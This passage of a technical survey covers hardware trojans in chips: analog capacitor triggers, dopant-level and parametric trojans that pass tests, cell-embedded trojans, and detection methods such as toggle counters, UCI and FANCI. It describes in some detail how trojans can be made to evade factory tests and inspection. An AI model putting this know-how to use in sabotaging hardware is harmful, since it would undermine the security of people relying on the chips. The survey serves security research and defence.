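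A2 also slows the chosen wire slightly, because the wire has to drive the trigger as well. In simulation, Yang and colleagues found an extra delay of 1.2 picoseconds, which is 0.03% of a 4-nanosecond clock cycle, although the paper reports 0.33%.

### Claims the team did not test

The experiment shows that an analog trigger can work reliably in real silicon and that a foundry has room to add one. That A2 would survive a factory test is an inference, because Yang and colleagues ran benchmark programs, while a factory test mostly shifts long strings of bits through the scan chains. During that shifting, wires that are quiet under normal software can switch constantly, so a trigger that needs only 7 to 14 toggles has little margin against firing by accident.

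Whether a scan test sets off the trojan probably depends on which wire the attacker chose. A division by zero requires every bit of the divisor to be 0, which shifted test data will seldom produce, so that wire may well stay inactive. The wires for signed and unsigned division are less certain to do so. Yang and colleagues also tuned the prototype to fire in every chip under all conditions, and an attacker who cared more about stealth could require a longer or faster burst. They add that a test might set off the trojan and still miss it, because most software runs the same whatever the privilege bit is. That applies to tests that run software, but a scan test reads flip-flops directly and might catch the changed bit.

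Most of the team's claims about defences also rest on reasoning. They argue that A2 would escape power and delay fingerprinting, on-chip temperature sensors, electron-microscope inspection, filling of the layout's empty space, and most ways of splitting manufacture between two factories, but they didn't try any of these defences on their chips. Good numbers support the power argument. The microscope argument rests on the remark that the trigger looks much like the gates around it, and the team itself suggests that an inspector could concentrate on the area near security-critical flip-flops.

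The team also didn't carry out the attack as a foundry would have to. They had synthesized the processor themselves and could match the names in the code to wires on the chip, which a foundry can't do. They did show that an attacker can find the privilege flip-flop in a netlist without meaningful names by running test cases that make it change at known moments. They expected modern PC processors to be easier targets because these have more suitable wires, but they didn't test this either.

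### Counting toggles on the chip

Yang and colleagues concluded that the best defence would be a trusted circuit that monitors the chip's digital behaviour while it runs. Hou and colleagues built one, called R2D2, to detect the burst of toggles that triggers A2. It counts how often a guarded wire switches within a fixed number of clock cycles and interrupts the processor if the count reaches a limit, ideally before the trojan's capacitor is full.

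The toggle limit determines which trojans R2D2 can catch. A burst may be split across two windows, with only half of its toggles in each. If a trojan needs *n* toggles and the limit is *A*, detection is certain only when *n* is at least 2*A*. When *n* is *A* or less, the trojan always fires unnoticed. Between those values, Hou and colleagues give the chance of detection as *n*/*A* − 1, so with a limit of 64, R2D2 would have a 50% chance of catching a trojan that needs 96 toggles.

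The R2D2 detector was tested in a manufactured processor that also contained an A2-style trojan. The processor was compatible with the ARM instruction set and made in a 130 nm process. R2D2 had a limit of 64 toggles of the guarded wire in a window of 256 clock cycles. The trojan changed a register from 0 to 1 as intended, and R2D2 raised its interrupt when a test program made the wire toggle quickly. The detector took about 80 gates.

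This trojan was fairly easy to catch because it needed 180 toggles in simulation. The triggers on the Michigan chips needed between 7 and 14, so a limit of 64 would have missed all of them. Catching them would take a single-digit limit, which normal programs would reach more often. Hou and colleagues reply that false alarms do little harm, since the interrupt routine can check whether the privilege bit has changed and then carry on. They also note that the defender has an exact digital counter, while the attacker must work with an analog circuit that varies from chip to chip. The experiment doesn't show how frequent false alarms would be, because ordinary programs had no reason to touch the guarded wire, which belonged to a bit with no function in that processor.

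Choosing which wires to guard is a harder problem. Hou and colleagues guarded one wire on their chip, but if 3% of the wires in a processor of 100,000 gates switch rarely enough for A2 to use, there are around 3,000 candidates. A foundry that can see which ones the designer has guarded will attach the trojan to another. They suggest combining many of these wires into one signal with XOR gates, and having the chip's owner choose the guarded wires after manufacture by setting switches. They checked that there was space for the switches but did not build them.

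### Searching a layout for capacitors

Guo and colleagues look for the trigger itself. Their program searches the list of transistors and capacitors extracted from a layout for capacitors large enough to work as a trigger at a realistic toggling rate. It then checks whether the surrounding switches could pump charge into them, and traces the signals controlling those switches back through the circuit. If any lead back to a register that software can write to, the program reports a trojan. On a small microcontroller with several trojans inserted, it found all of them in 5.8 seconds with no false alarms.

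The program needs a precise description of the trigger to limit false alarms. Guo and colleagues wrongly concluded that only A2's arrangement of the two capacitors and their switches could work. They had considered three others and ruled them out because, they argued, those arrangements reduce the stored charge and so can't overcome leakage. In *Revisiting Capacitor-Based Trojan Design*, Bidmeshki, Subramani and Makris simulated A2's arrangement and five alternatives in a 15 nm process. All six worked as triggers, including two that Guo and colleagues had ruled out.

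| Arrangement | What changes from A2 | Toggling rate (MHz) | Time to fire (ns) | Found by Guo's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | – | 26.3 | 665 | yes |
| Discharging | main capacitor starts full, and toggling drains it | 45.0 | 366 | no |
| Series | the two capacitors charge in a chain | 33.8 | 577 | no |
| Distributed | several small capacitors replace the main one | 60.2 | 390 | no |
| Many-phase | as distributed, with a separate wire for each part | 85.5 | 323 | no |
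| Charge pump | the small capacitor adds its voltage to the supply's | 17.9 | 700 | no |

In the discharging version, a weak circuit keeps the capacitor full, rapid toggling drains it faster than the circuit can refill it, and the trojan fires when the voltage is low. Guo and colleagues wrongly assumed that a trigger has to fill a capacitor. The distributed and many-phase versions escape detection because each of their capacitors is below the program's minimum size. The many-phase version may also get past R2D2, because it spreads the activity over several wires.

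Bidmeshki and colleagues have a stake in this dispute, because two of them had helped build VeriCoq-IFT, a competing tool that labels sensitive signals and follows them through a circuit's transistors. Guo and colleagues had criticised that tool for flagging harmless capacitor circuits. Bidmeshki and colleagues accept that it produces some false positives, but maintain that it can find all the new variants if the user labels the right signals. Whichever tool is better, their simulations are persuasive evidence that a detector that recognises one arrangement of capacitors gives little protection against an attacker who can choose another.

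Both tools can examine a layout returned by an outside back-end firm, but they can't check for a trojan added at the foundry unless someone first reconstructs the circuit from the chip.

### A trigger without fast toggling

R2D2 relies on A2's need for a wire that toggles quickly. *DELTA* (Gupta, Desai and colleagues, 2022) removes that need by taking the toggling from the chip's clock, which never stops. Its circuit turns each clock cycle into a short pulse that adds charge to the capacitor, but only while a chosen wire is at 1. The attacker's program only has to hold that wire at 1 for long enough, about 40 clock cycles in one example, so a toggle counter on the wire would register a single change.

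DELTA needs 29 or 32 transistors, depending on the version, compared with 7 to 11 for A2. It also draws more power, 2 or 17 microwatts at 500 MHz. Gupta and colleagues call it the stealthiest analog trigger available, but they tested it only in simulation and did not report running normal programs on a processor that contained it. DELTA makes it easier to find a suitable wire, but an attacker would still have to search for one, because many wires stay at 1 for 40 cycles during ordinary work.

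They also tested DELTA against a detection method called the Built-In Acceleration Structure, which switches a suspected wire very fast during testing and compares the chip's outputs with the correct ones. The method triggered the 29-transistor version in five of six trials when the trojan took its pulses from the main clock. It never triggered the other version, which empties its capacitor as soon as the wire returns to 0. Moving the trojan to a delayed copy of the clock hid both versions.

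All these tests require the defender to suspect the right wire. *Guaranteed Activation of Capacitive Trojan Triggers During Post Production Test* describes a method that doesn't. The tester pulses the chip's supply voltage, which opens another path for charge into a trojan's capacitor, so the trigger fires without its input condition occurring. Ordinary electrical measurements are more likely to detect the trojan once it is active. The method worked in SPICE simulations, but a trial on a manufactured chip would be much stronger evidence.

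Another way to detect analog trojans is to measure the chip's electrical behavior. In *Analog Trojan Detection Circuits and Validation Methods* (2021), a CHEST project at Northeastern University, Shrivastava and Fei set out to do this with a supply-current sensor sensitive to tens of nanoamperes. At 1 volt, A2's standard trigger draws about 500 nanoamperes during an attack and the version with thick insulation draws about 5, so such a sensor might detect the first and miss the second. It would also have to distinguish either current from the processor's, which is roughly 20 milliamperes. *Designing and Defending Novel Ultra-stealthy and Controllable Design-time Analog-domain Hardware Trojans*, a research poster, proposes using ring oscillators, loops of gates whose frequency shifts when electrical conditions on the chip change.

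Attackers can adapt to these defences too. Researchers in Tennessee and Vienna developed a method for detecting capacitor trojans and also designed a stealthier trojan that evaded it, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Framework To Detect Capacitance-Based Analog Hardware Trojans And Mitigate The Effects*.

### Triggers outside the digital circuit

A2, its variants and DELTA all depend on a digital signal that software can control. More recent work targets chips that process analog signals, such as amplifiers and sensors. Ramos-Brito (2025), in *An Ultra-Low-Power, Area-Efficient All-Analog Trojan with Temporal Power Supply Triggering*, designed a trojan that accumulates charge in response to noise on the power supply. Its payload corrupts the readings of a circuit that uses a person's heartbeat to confirm their identity. Ramos-Brito had the trojan manufactured in a 55 nm process,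 but the thesis reports simulation results and leaves tests of the finished chip for later.

*SPICED* (2024) uses a language model to look for trojans in analog circuit netlists before manufacture. *LATENT* (2025) uses one to insert trojans into such netlists and evaluate them.

*SenTrojan* differs most from A2 because its triggers respond to physical signals such as sound, ultrasound, laser light or radio interference. The attacker needs no access to the computer behind the sensor. In one of its two designs, a filter passes only a chosen frequency, a capacitor holds the peak of the filtered signal, and the payload acts if the peak stays above a threshold for a set time, which is longer than a typical factory test. The other design has no separate trigger and alters the sensor's existing parts so that a strong high-frequency signal produces a false reading.

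The team built these trojans into 14 sensors of six physical types. The trigger signal activated them more than 95% of the time on average, and before activation the sensors' output was over 97% similar to that of unmodified ones. The design with the filter never triggered by accident in their tests. To find such a trojan by testing, a factory would have to expose each sensor to the right physical signal, at the right strength, for longer than it normally spends testing a part.

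## Can a chip be subverted without adding any circuit?

A2 is small, but it is still an extra circuit, and an inspector who photographs the chip could in principle notice it. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, describes trojans that add no transistors or wires. The foundry changes only the doping, the small amounts of other elements added to silicon to make it conduct. An earlier trojan had used doping to make chips age faster, but its designers could not predict when a chip would fail. Becker and colleagues used doping to control what a gate does.

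### The always-one inverter

N-type silicon is doped to conduct through extra electrons, and p-type silicon is doped to conduct through missing ones. Where the two types meet, current flows in only one direction. A transistor has two doped regions, the source and the drain, which sit in a larger region of the opposite type called a well. A gate above them controls whether current flows between them.

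An inverter outputs the opposite of its input and consists of two transistors. The upper one connects the output to the supply voltage when the input is 0, and the lower one connects it to ground when the input is 1. Becker and colleagues change this in two steps:

1. The upper transistor should have p-type regions in an n-type well. The foundry makes the regions n-type instead, so nothing separates them from the well. Chips normally connect that well to the supply voltage, so the output is now permanently connected to the supply too.
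2. The lower transistor would still pull the output towards ground when the input is 1. The foundry therefore puts p-type dopant under its source contact, which cuts the transistor off from ground.

The inverter now outputs 1 whatever its input. Its metal wires, polysilicon (the material of the transistor gates) and active areas (the regions open to doping) keep their original shapes, which inspectors normally compare with the layout. Companies already sell a similar doping technique for hiding circuits from people who would copy them, which is good evidence that a foundry could make such a trojan.

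Stuck-at tests are designed to find outputs that never change, so the attacker needs a part of the chip where a stuck output goes unnoticed.

### A random number generator with 32 unknown bits

Becker and colleagues found a way to subvert, without adding any circuit, the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces numbers for encryption keys. They worked on a design based on Intel's published descriptions. In this design, a noisy circuit supplies random bits, a second circuit condenses them into seeds, and a third, the rate matcher, uses the seeds to produce 128-bit outputs.

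The rate matcher stores two 128-bit values, a key *K* and a counter *c*. For each output *r*, it adds 1 to *c* and encrypts the result with AES:

*r* = AES_K(*c*).

It then encrypts the next two counter values and XORs the results into *K* and *c*, so both change unpredictably. Fresh seeds arrive after at most 512 outputs, and usually much sooner. Someone who knows neither *K* nor *c* has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing an output.

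The trojan freezes all 128 flip-flops that hold *K*, and all but *n* of those that hold *c*, at values the attacker chose. Each output then depends on only *n* unknown bits. With *n* = 32, an attacker can try all of the about 4.3 billion possible outputs in seconds. Freezing a flip-flop means changing the doping of four of its 32 transistors, so for *n* = 32 the trojan alters 896 transistors in 224 flip-flops.

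With *n* = 32, the generator's output passed every test in NIST's statistical suite. AES turns inputs that differ in only a few bits into outputs that look unrelated, so the numbers have none of the patterns these tests measure.

Looking for repeated outputs would have been a simpler way to expose this version. With only 4.3 billion possible outputs, the first repeat comes after about 82,000 outputs on average, or 1.3 megabytes of data, while a sound 128-bit generator would practically never repeat one. The attacker can make repeats rarer by leaving more bits free. With *n* = 64, the first repeat takes about 5 billion outputs, but the attacker would need centuries to try every key at a billion a second.

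### Passing the self-test with the wrong answers

On most chips, a scan chain would reveal a frozen flip-flop at once, because every bit shifted through it would come out the same. Intel left scan chains and test ports out of the generator because they could also help an attacker. The generator relies instead on a built-in self-test that runs each time the chip powers up.

The self-test replaces the noisy circuit with a fixed stream of bits and computes a 32-bit checksum of the generator's last four outputs, 512 bits in all. It then reconnects the noisy circuit and checks the quality of the noise. The frozen generator produces the wrong 512 bits, but it passes if they happen to have the right checksum.

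An attacker who knows the fixed stream can arrange this before manufacture by simulating the frozen generator with different constants until the checksum matches. Each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻³², so the search takes 2³² attempts on average, or about 4.3 billion. Becker and colleagues give half that number, which would be correct if exactly one of 2³² candidates worked. The difference hardly matters, because even the longer search takes 72 minutes at a million attempts a second. About 2¹⁹² of the 2²²⁴ ways to set the frozen bits should pass.

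If the attacker chooses the constants well, the self-test still catches ordinary defects. The attacker could instead disable the self-test's error signal, but a test that never rejected a chip would look suspicious.

Becker and colleagues did not manufacture a chip. Their conference slides suggest that the hardest part in practice would be reverse-engineering the design and learning how the manufacturer tests it.

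Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015), in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, reproduced the attack on a 4-bit generator, using a self-test with eight patterns and a 4-bit checksum. Freezing one flip-flop at 0 changed several of the outputs but left the final checksum unchanged at 0101.

The attacker has to know the test patterns before manufacture, and Dubrova and colleagues propose two ways to prevent that. In the first, the buyer or a trusted company programs a key into the finished chip. The key determines the test patterns, and the buyer calculates the matching checksum by simulation. A generator whose constants suit the old patterns would then have only about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing. The key does not have to stay secret afterwards, because the owner can replace it. In the second, a remote server sends each device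 new patterns for every test and checks the answer itself, which adds network traffic.

The remote version is harder for a foundry to defeat because the pass-or-fail decision is made outside the chip. A foundry could still try to add a switch that unfreezes the flip-flops during tests, but an inspector could then find the added circuit. Dubrova and colleagues did not report building either version, and they left possible workarounds to future work.

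### Leaking a key without a wrong output

Becker and colleagues also designed a trojan that never changes a logical value. It targets an S-box, the part of AES that substitutes one byte for another. A chip's power consumption depends on the data it processes, and an attacker who measures it over many encryptions can often work out the key. To guard against this, the S-box uses a style of logic called iMDPL, in which each gate computes both a signal and its opposite. A random mask bit determines which wire carries which, so power consumption should reveal little about the data.

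The trojan alters two cells inside a single AND gate. In a normal cell, either the upper transistors connect the output to the supply or the lower ones connect it to ground. The trojan's doping shorts out two of the upper transistors and weakens the others by covering a smaller part of their area. For one combination of inputs, both halves of the cell now conduct at once. The lower half is stronger, so the output stays at 0 as it should, but current flows straight from the supply to ground.

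This happens exactly when the AND gate's real inputs are 1 and 0, whatever the mask bit is. The table shows the gate's simulated energy use in femtojoules, averaged over both mask values.

| Real inputs | Original gate | Gate with trojan |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 63.4 | 61.3 |
| 0, 1 | 66.1 | 63.1 |
| 1, 0 | 67.6 | 120.7 |
| 1, 1 | 63.8 | 62.1 |

An attacker who knows which gate to target guesses part of the key, predicts when the gate should draw extra current, and compares the predictions with the measured power. In simulation, the correlation reached 0.997 for the correct key. The simulation had no measurement noise and left out the rest of the chip, so a real attack would need many more measurements. However, the extra current continues after the other gates have finished switching, which makes it easier to measure.

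The team then tried several standard power attacks, as an evaluation laboratory might. One recovered the key equally well from the clean and altered S-boxes because of a known weakness in iMDPL. The others failed on the altered S-box. This result was partly by design, since the team had simulated all 512 combinations of input and mask to find a gate they could alter without these attacks revealing the change. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that other power attacks might detect the trojan.

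### Making dopants visible

Becker and colleagues wrote that inspectors could not detect their changes with state-of-the-art optical methods. They acknowledged that a dedicated setup might identify the dopants, but thought this impractical for a design with millions of transistors. A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an ordinary scanning electron microscope could identify the dopants.

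Their method, passive voltage contrast, was already used to find faults in chips. The microscope fires electrons at the surface and counts the electrons that come out. At a suitable beam energy, more electrons leave than arrive, so the surface becomes positively charged and draws replacements from the surrounding silicon. A metal contact connected to a large conducting region regains electrons easily and looks bright. If a junction between n-type and p-type silicon blocks the flow, the contact stays positively charged, pulls escaping electrons back and looks dark.

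The team polished a 180 nm test chip down to its contacts and photographed an array of 100 cells. The cells came from a technique for hiding circuits from copyists, not from a trojan, but their outputs were fixed through doping in the same way. The differences in doping were hardly distinguishable under an optical microscope but clear under an electron microscope. A journal version of the study reports that imaging with a focused ion beam also works.

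Looking for dopant changes means imaging one more layer, which takes about as much work as imaging the lowest metal layer. Dubrova and colleagues put the work at 16 times that of a metal layer, but Sugawara and colleagues give that figure as an upper limit for telling apart all four combinations of dopant and well. At lower magnification, p-type contacts in an n-type well looked white and the other three combinations looked black. That should be enough to catch the always-one inverter, which has n-type contacts where p-type ones belong. The team estimates that covering an AES circuit of 15,000 gates at this magnification takes 77 images. The higher magnification could take about 1,200.

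The result refutes the claim that dopant trojans are invisible, although inspection still destroys the chip. Sugawara and colleagues expected their method to scale to newer processes, but their chip's features were large even for 2014, and Becker and colleagues had used a finer 45 nm cell library. Engineers are still improving the technique. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) describes a system that combines ion milling with the microscope, because moving samples through air between separate machines contaminates them.

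Passive voltage contrast shows which type of dopant lies under a contact. A trojan that keeps the right type but uses less of it may be much harder to see.

### Gates that fail only under stress

Trojans of this kind are called parametric because they change a transistor's electrical properties without changing its function. In *Parametric Trojans for Fault-Injection Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware*, Kumar, Jovanovic and colleagues (2014) weakened a few gates in a circuit for PRINCE, a small encryption algorithm. The foundry can weaken a gate by reducing the doped area, which requires changing the shape of a mask, or by reducing the dopant concentration, which requires an extra mask and two extra manufacturing steps.

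The weakened gates work properly at the normal supply voltage but fail first when the voltage drops slightly. The attacker chooses them so that a failure changes just four bits at a particular stage of the encryption. The attacker then compares correct and faulty outputs to narrow down the possible keys, and four or five such faults are enough to recover the whole key.

The faults are rare even at reduced voltage. In a talk on the same work, Kumar and colleagues put the probability of a useful fault at about 1 in 100,000 when the voltage is 10% low, so five faults would take around half a million encryptions. When the voltage is 20% low, the trojan activates about once in a thousand encryptions. Functional tests at normal voltage cannot find the trojan, and a tester who saw an error at low voltage would have no reason to think it malicious. A voltage alarm on the chip is little help, because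 normal operation also produces dips of about 10%. Limiting the number of encryptions under one key would stop the attack without revealing the trojan. These results come from simulation.

In *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* (2020), Ghandali, Moos and colleagues tested a parametric trojan on real chips. They criticised the earlier S-box trojan because iMDPL leaks information even without a trojan. They instead targeted a circuit for the cipher PRESENT whose protection is mathematically proven secure against basic power attacks.

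The protection splits each secret value into three random-looking shares, which give the secret when XORed together. Each part of the circuit handles only two shares, so its power consumption reveals nothing about the secret as long as the shares are evenly distributed. To keep them even, the designer can add the same correction term *C* to two of the three output shares *F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃. The two copies cancel out:

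(*F*₁ ⊕ *C*) ⊕ *F*₂ ⊕ (*F*₃ ⊕ *C*) = *F*₁ ⊕ *F*₂ ⊕ *F*₃.

The trojan slows down the paths that compute the two copies of *C*. At the chip's specified speed, both copies arrive in time. If the attacker raises the clock frequency or lowers the supply voltage far enough, both arrive too late to be included in the calculation. The output is still correct, but the shares are no longer evenly distributed and the power consumption leaks information about the key.

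The chip makes errors in a range of clock speeds between its normal speed and the speed at which it leaks. A tester who gradually raised the clock frequency would see the chip fail and might well conclude that it had reached its maximum working speed.

Ghandali and colleagues had the circuit manufactured in 90 nm and 65 nm processes. Measurements confirmed that both chips leaked when triggered and stayed protected otherwise. This is stronger evidence than the earlier simulations, but the team had to add a few cells, amounting to less than 0.5% of the cipher's area. They argue that other designs would need none.

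Temperature can also be a trigger. In *Stealthy parametric hardware Trojans in VLSI Circuits*, Ghandali (2019) describes a random number generator that works correctly under normal conditions but becomes predictable at a specific high temperature.

### Trojans inside standard cells

An attacker can also keep a trojan out of the netlist by hiding it inside the standard cells, whose transistors the netlist does not list. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, from July 2026, presents a program that automates this. The program searches a design for cells whose inputs rarely take a certain combination of values. It then adds a small circuit inside the cell to corrupt the cell's output after a chosen sequence of these rare events. The attacker is a foundry or the supplier of the cell library.

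These trojans add transistors without changing the netlist. In four test designs, altering 10 to 20 cells increased the area by anywhere from 0.03%, for an AES circuit of about 161,000 gates, to 3.63%, for a communication circuit of about 2,000 gates. Altering 100 cells in a third design increased the area by about 11.5%, which would be much harder to hide.

None of the detection methods in the experiment found the trojans. The methods included 100,000 random tests, MERO, machine-learning tools that examine the netlist, and equivalence checking. The last two could hardly have succeeded, because they compare or classify netlists and the netlist had not changed. The experiment shows that these checks depend on the cell library being correct, but it provides little evidence of how well the trojans would survive a check of the cells themselves. The natural defence is to compare each cell's transistors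 with its stated function, and a library has far fewer cells to check than a chip has gates. That would catch a dishonest library supplier, but a foundry could still alter the cells after the check, much as it could swap one genuine cell for another that looks the same.

### Escaping inspection or escaping tests

Yang and colleagues describe dopant trojans as one extreme of a trade-off. A trojan made only from existing transistors is hard to find by inspection, but it cannot include a sophisticated trigger, so functional tests are more likely to expose it. A2 adds a small circuit to provide a trigger that ordinary programs are unlikely to set off.

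The trade-off applies to a frozen gate in a part of the chip that the factory tests thoroughly. It did not apply to the random number generator, because the generator's only functional test was fixed in advance and ended in a short checksum. The altered S-box needs no trigger because its outputs are always correct.

Parametric trojans weaken the trade-off further, because they can be triggered without an added circuit. Most of those described here respond to voltage, clock speed or temperature, so the attacker has to control those conditions, whereas A2's attacker only has to run a program. Ghandali and colleagues also describe an earlier design that doesn't require such control. It slows the gates along one rarely used path through a multiplier, so the multiplier gives a wrong answer for only very few combinations of inputs. An attacker who can choose the numbers being multiplied can cause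 that error on purpose, and the earlier work showed how to use such errors to attack a method for agreeing on encryption keys.

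## Can analysis of the design pick out suspicious logic?

A dishonest designer or block supplier has to leave the trojan in files that the defender can read. A modern design can have millions of lines of code, far too many to check closely, so researchers have looked for ways to narrow the search. Most of their methods are based on the observation that a trojan that stays inactive during testing must contain logic that does very little in those tests.

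### Logic that could be a wire

Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, turned this observation into a procedure called unused circuit identification (UCI). In their example, a circuit should always pass on a signal called Good, but a rogue designer wants it to pass on a signal called Attack when two control bits are both 1. The designer writes three lines of code:

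- X is Good if the first control bit is 0, and Attack otherwise.
- Y is Good if the second control bit is 0, and Attack otherwise.
- The output is X if the first control bit is 0, and Y otherwise.

| Control bits | X | Y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Good | Good | Good |
| 01 | Good | Attack | Good |
| 10 | Attack | Good | Good |
| 11 | Attack | Attack | Attack |

Tests that use only the first three rows reach full code coverage, and the output is correct each time.

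UCI lists every pair of signals in which one depends on the other, directly or through other logic. This design has eight such pairs. UCI then runs the design's ordinary tests and deletes a pair as soon as its two signals differ. After the three tests above, the only pair left is Good and the output. An engineer could replace everything between those two signals with a wire and all the tests would still pass, so UCI flags that logic as suspicious.

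Hicks and colleagues tried UCI on the core of the Leon3 processor, with three attacks modelled on the Illinois malicious processor. In the version with a privilege attack, UCI started with 3,046 pairs. The tests supplied with the processor reduced these to 103, official certification tests to 87, and extra tests by the team to 39. One of the 39 belonged to the attack. UCI also flagged the attacks in the other two versions, where 39 and 46 pairs remained. An engineer could review that many by hand, but the team instead used a system called BlueChip to remove the flagged logic and do its work in software.

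Hicks and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might slip a false test into the test suite, or change only outputs that no test checks. They did not consider an attacker who arranges the gates so that no pair of signals stays equal.

### Trojans that keep busy

A team that included two of UCI's inventors found such arrangements a year later. Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, in *Defeating UCI*, considered small circuits with ordinary inputs *i* and two trigger inputs, where the trigger fires when both trigger inputs are 1. Writing *C*(*i*, 00) for the output when both are 0, they looked for circuits that met three definitions:

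- A circuit is admissible if the trigger inputs make no difference until the trigger fires, so *C*(*i*, 00) = *C*(*i*, 01) = *C*(*i*, 10) for every *i*. It then passes any test that doesn't fire the trigger.
- It is obviously malicious if firing the trigger changes the output for at least one *i*, so *C*(*i*, 11) ≠ *C*(*i*, 00).
- It is stealthy if every pair of dependent signals differs for at least one input that doesn't fire the trigger. Thorough tests will then make UCI delete every pair.

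Their program built circuits of up to three gates from every possible selection of five gate types, and kept those that met all three definitions. Each search stopped after ten minutes, so it may have missed some. The searches still found 2,317 circuits, including some larger ones that the program built along the way. Between them, these circuits computed 75 different functions. Only 240 functions of two ordinary and two trigger inputs can be both admissible and malicious, so an attacker has plenty to choose from. (The paper gives 256, but that includes 16 functions in which the trigger changes nothing.)

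The smallest circuit has two multiplexers, which each output one of two signals depending on a third. The first outputs *h*, which equals *i*₀ when *t*₁ is 0 and *t*₀ when *t*₁ is 1. The second outputs *f*, which equals *h* when *i*₀ is 0 and *i*₁ when *i*₀ is 1.

| *i*₀ | *i*₁ | *h*, *f* when *t*₁ = 0 | *h*, *f* when *t*₁ = 1, *t*₀ = 0 | *h*, *f* when the trigger fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
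| 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Until the trigger fires, *f* is 1 only when *i*₀ and *i*₁ are both 1, so the circuit behaves like an AND gate. After the trigger fires, *f* is also 1 whenever *i*₀ is 0. A gate meant to grant access only when two conditions hold would then also grant it whenever the first condition fails. UCI flags nothing, because *h* and *f* differ in the third row when *t*₁ is 0, and four harmless tests can separate every pair of signals in the circuit.

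Sturton and colleagues considered several repairs to UCI, including breaking multiplexers down into simpler gates and looking for logic that a single gate could replace, as well as logic that a wire could replace. They found circuits that escaped each repair.

They then rebuilt the privilege attack that UCI had caught on the Leon3. In the new version, running a particular instruction twice in a row puts the processor into supervisor mode, in which a program can do anything. The change added a net 12 lines of code, and the processor still passed the official certification tests. The team loaded the processor onto a reprogrammable chip and ran Linux on it, and an ordinary program was able to use the backdoor.

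UCI missed the new attack only after Sturton and colleagues added one use of the chosen instruction to the tests. The original tests never used it, so the signals for recognising it were always 0, which UCI detected. Sturton and colleagues' own rules did not let the attacker control the tests, but they argue that a real attacker would pick an instruction that the tests use, but never twice in a row. This is convincing as long as the attacker knows roughly what the tests contain, which they had assumed from the start.

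The attack also showed that more thorough testing makes UCI less likely to flag a trojan, because each additional test can delete pairs but never restore them. More tests are also more likely to fire the trigger, unless the trigger is long.

### Why the circuit alone cannot show malice

Sturton and colleagues could recognise their malicious circuits only because they had kept the trigger inputs separate from the ordinary ones. In most real circuits, every input contributes to normal operation. Suppose that changing the supposed trigger inputs from 00 to 01 changes the output for some setting of the other inputs, as it would in an adder. The output for 11 must then differ from at least one of those two outputs. A test that treats a different output for 11 as a sign of malice would therefore flag every such circuit, including harmless ones.

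Design analysis lacks a statement of what the circuit should do. A circuit that responds to one particular 32-bit value could be a backdoor or the part of a chip that recognises a memory address. Test results cannot replace that statement because they cover too few inputs. Sturton and colleagues conclude that anyone proposing a detection method should say which class of malicious circuits it covers and justify why that class is large enough. They add that defenders could write a complete specification for a small, critical part of a chip. Formally verifying the rules for entering supervisor mode would have exposed the backdoor they built.

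The argument rules out a detector that is always right without a specification, but a detector could still be right often. Two tools of this kind appeared in 2013.

### Inputs that hardly matter

FANCI, from Columbia University, doesn't use tests at all. It measures how much each input of a piece of logic affects the output, using a score called the control value:

control value = (rows of the truth table in which flipping the input changes the output) / (all rows).

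Zhang, Yuan and Xu, in *DeTrust* (2014), give a small example. A circuit should compute *d*₁ AND *d*₂, but a trojan makes it output *d*₂ alone when *t*₁ and *t*₂ are both 1. Its output is

*f* = *d*₂ ∧ (*d*₁ ∨ (*t*₁ ∧ *t*₂)),

and its truth table has 16 rows.

| Input | When flipping it changes *f* | Rows | Control value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t*₁ | *t*₂ = 1, *d*₁ = 0, *d*₂ = 1 | 2 | 0.125 |
| *t*₂ | *t*₁ = 1, *d*₁ = 0, *d*₂ = 1 | 2 | 0.125 |
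| *d*₁ | *d*₂ = 1 and the trigger is off | 6 | 0.375 |
| *d*₂ | *d*₁ = 1 or the trigger is on | 10 | 0.625 |

The mean control value is 0.3125, whereas both inputs of a clean AND gate score 0.5. Longer triggers stand out far more, because each trigger input has a control value of 2⁻⁶⁵ when there are 64 of them instead of two.

FANCI summarises the control values for each wire, for example as a mean or median, and flags wires that score below a threshold. It estimates the values from a sample of truth table rows, since the full table may be too large to evaluate. FANCI runs no tests, so the defender doesn't have to trust a test writer. However, an attacker can also run FANCI on a trojan before delivering it.

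VeriTrust, from Zhang's group in Hong Kong, records which input combinations the design's tests produced and treats the output for every other combination as free to be 0 or 1. If some way of filling in these free values makes an input unnecessary, VeriTrust flags that input as a possible trigger. In the example above, tests that never set *t*₁ and *t*₂ to 1 together leave four rows free. Filling them in to match *d*₁ AND *d*₂ makes both trigger inputs unnecessary, so VeriTrust flags both. Rearranging the gates, which defeated UCI, does not defeat VeriTrust because the function stays the same.

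Both tools flagged every trojan in the Trust-Hub collection, a public set of circuits with trojans inserted for research.

### A contest against FANCI

FANCI's inventors then invited other research groups to try to evade it. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest, in which teams from several continents hid backdoors in designs of their choice. The Columbia group had about three days to analyse the entries and spent roughly an hour on each by hand. A team could earn up to five points for an undetected backdoor that would also survive good testing, but only one for a backdoor that was frequently active.

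The Columbia group found every stealthy backdoor. One used a 66-bit code, which made it easy to detect because FANCI examines wires inside the design, where a 66-input AND gate stands out. The group missed most of the frequently active backdoors because their control values are not unusually low. Waksman and colleagues say ordinary testing should catch those, which is reasonable for a backdoor that often corrupts an output. But one of the missed backdoors acted during a reset and another on the falling edge of the clock, and Waksman and colleagues concede that hasty testing may neglect both conditions.

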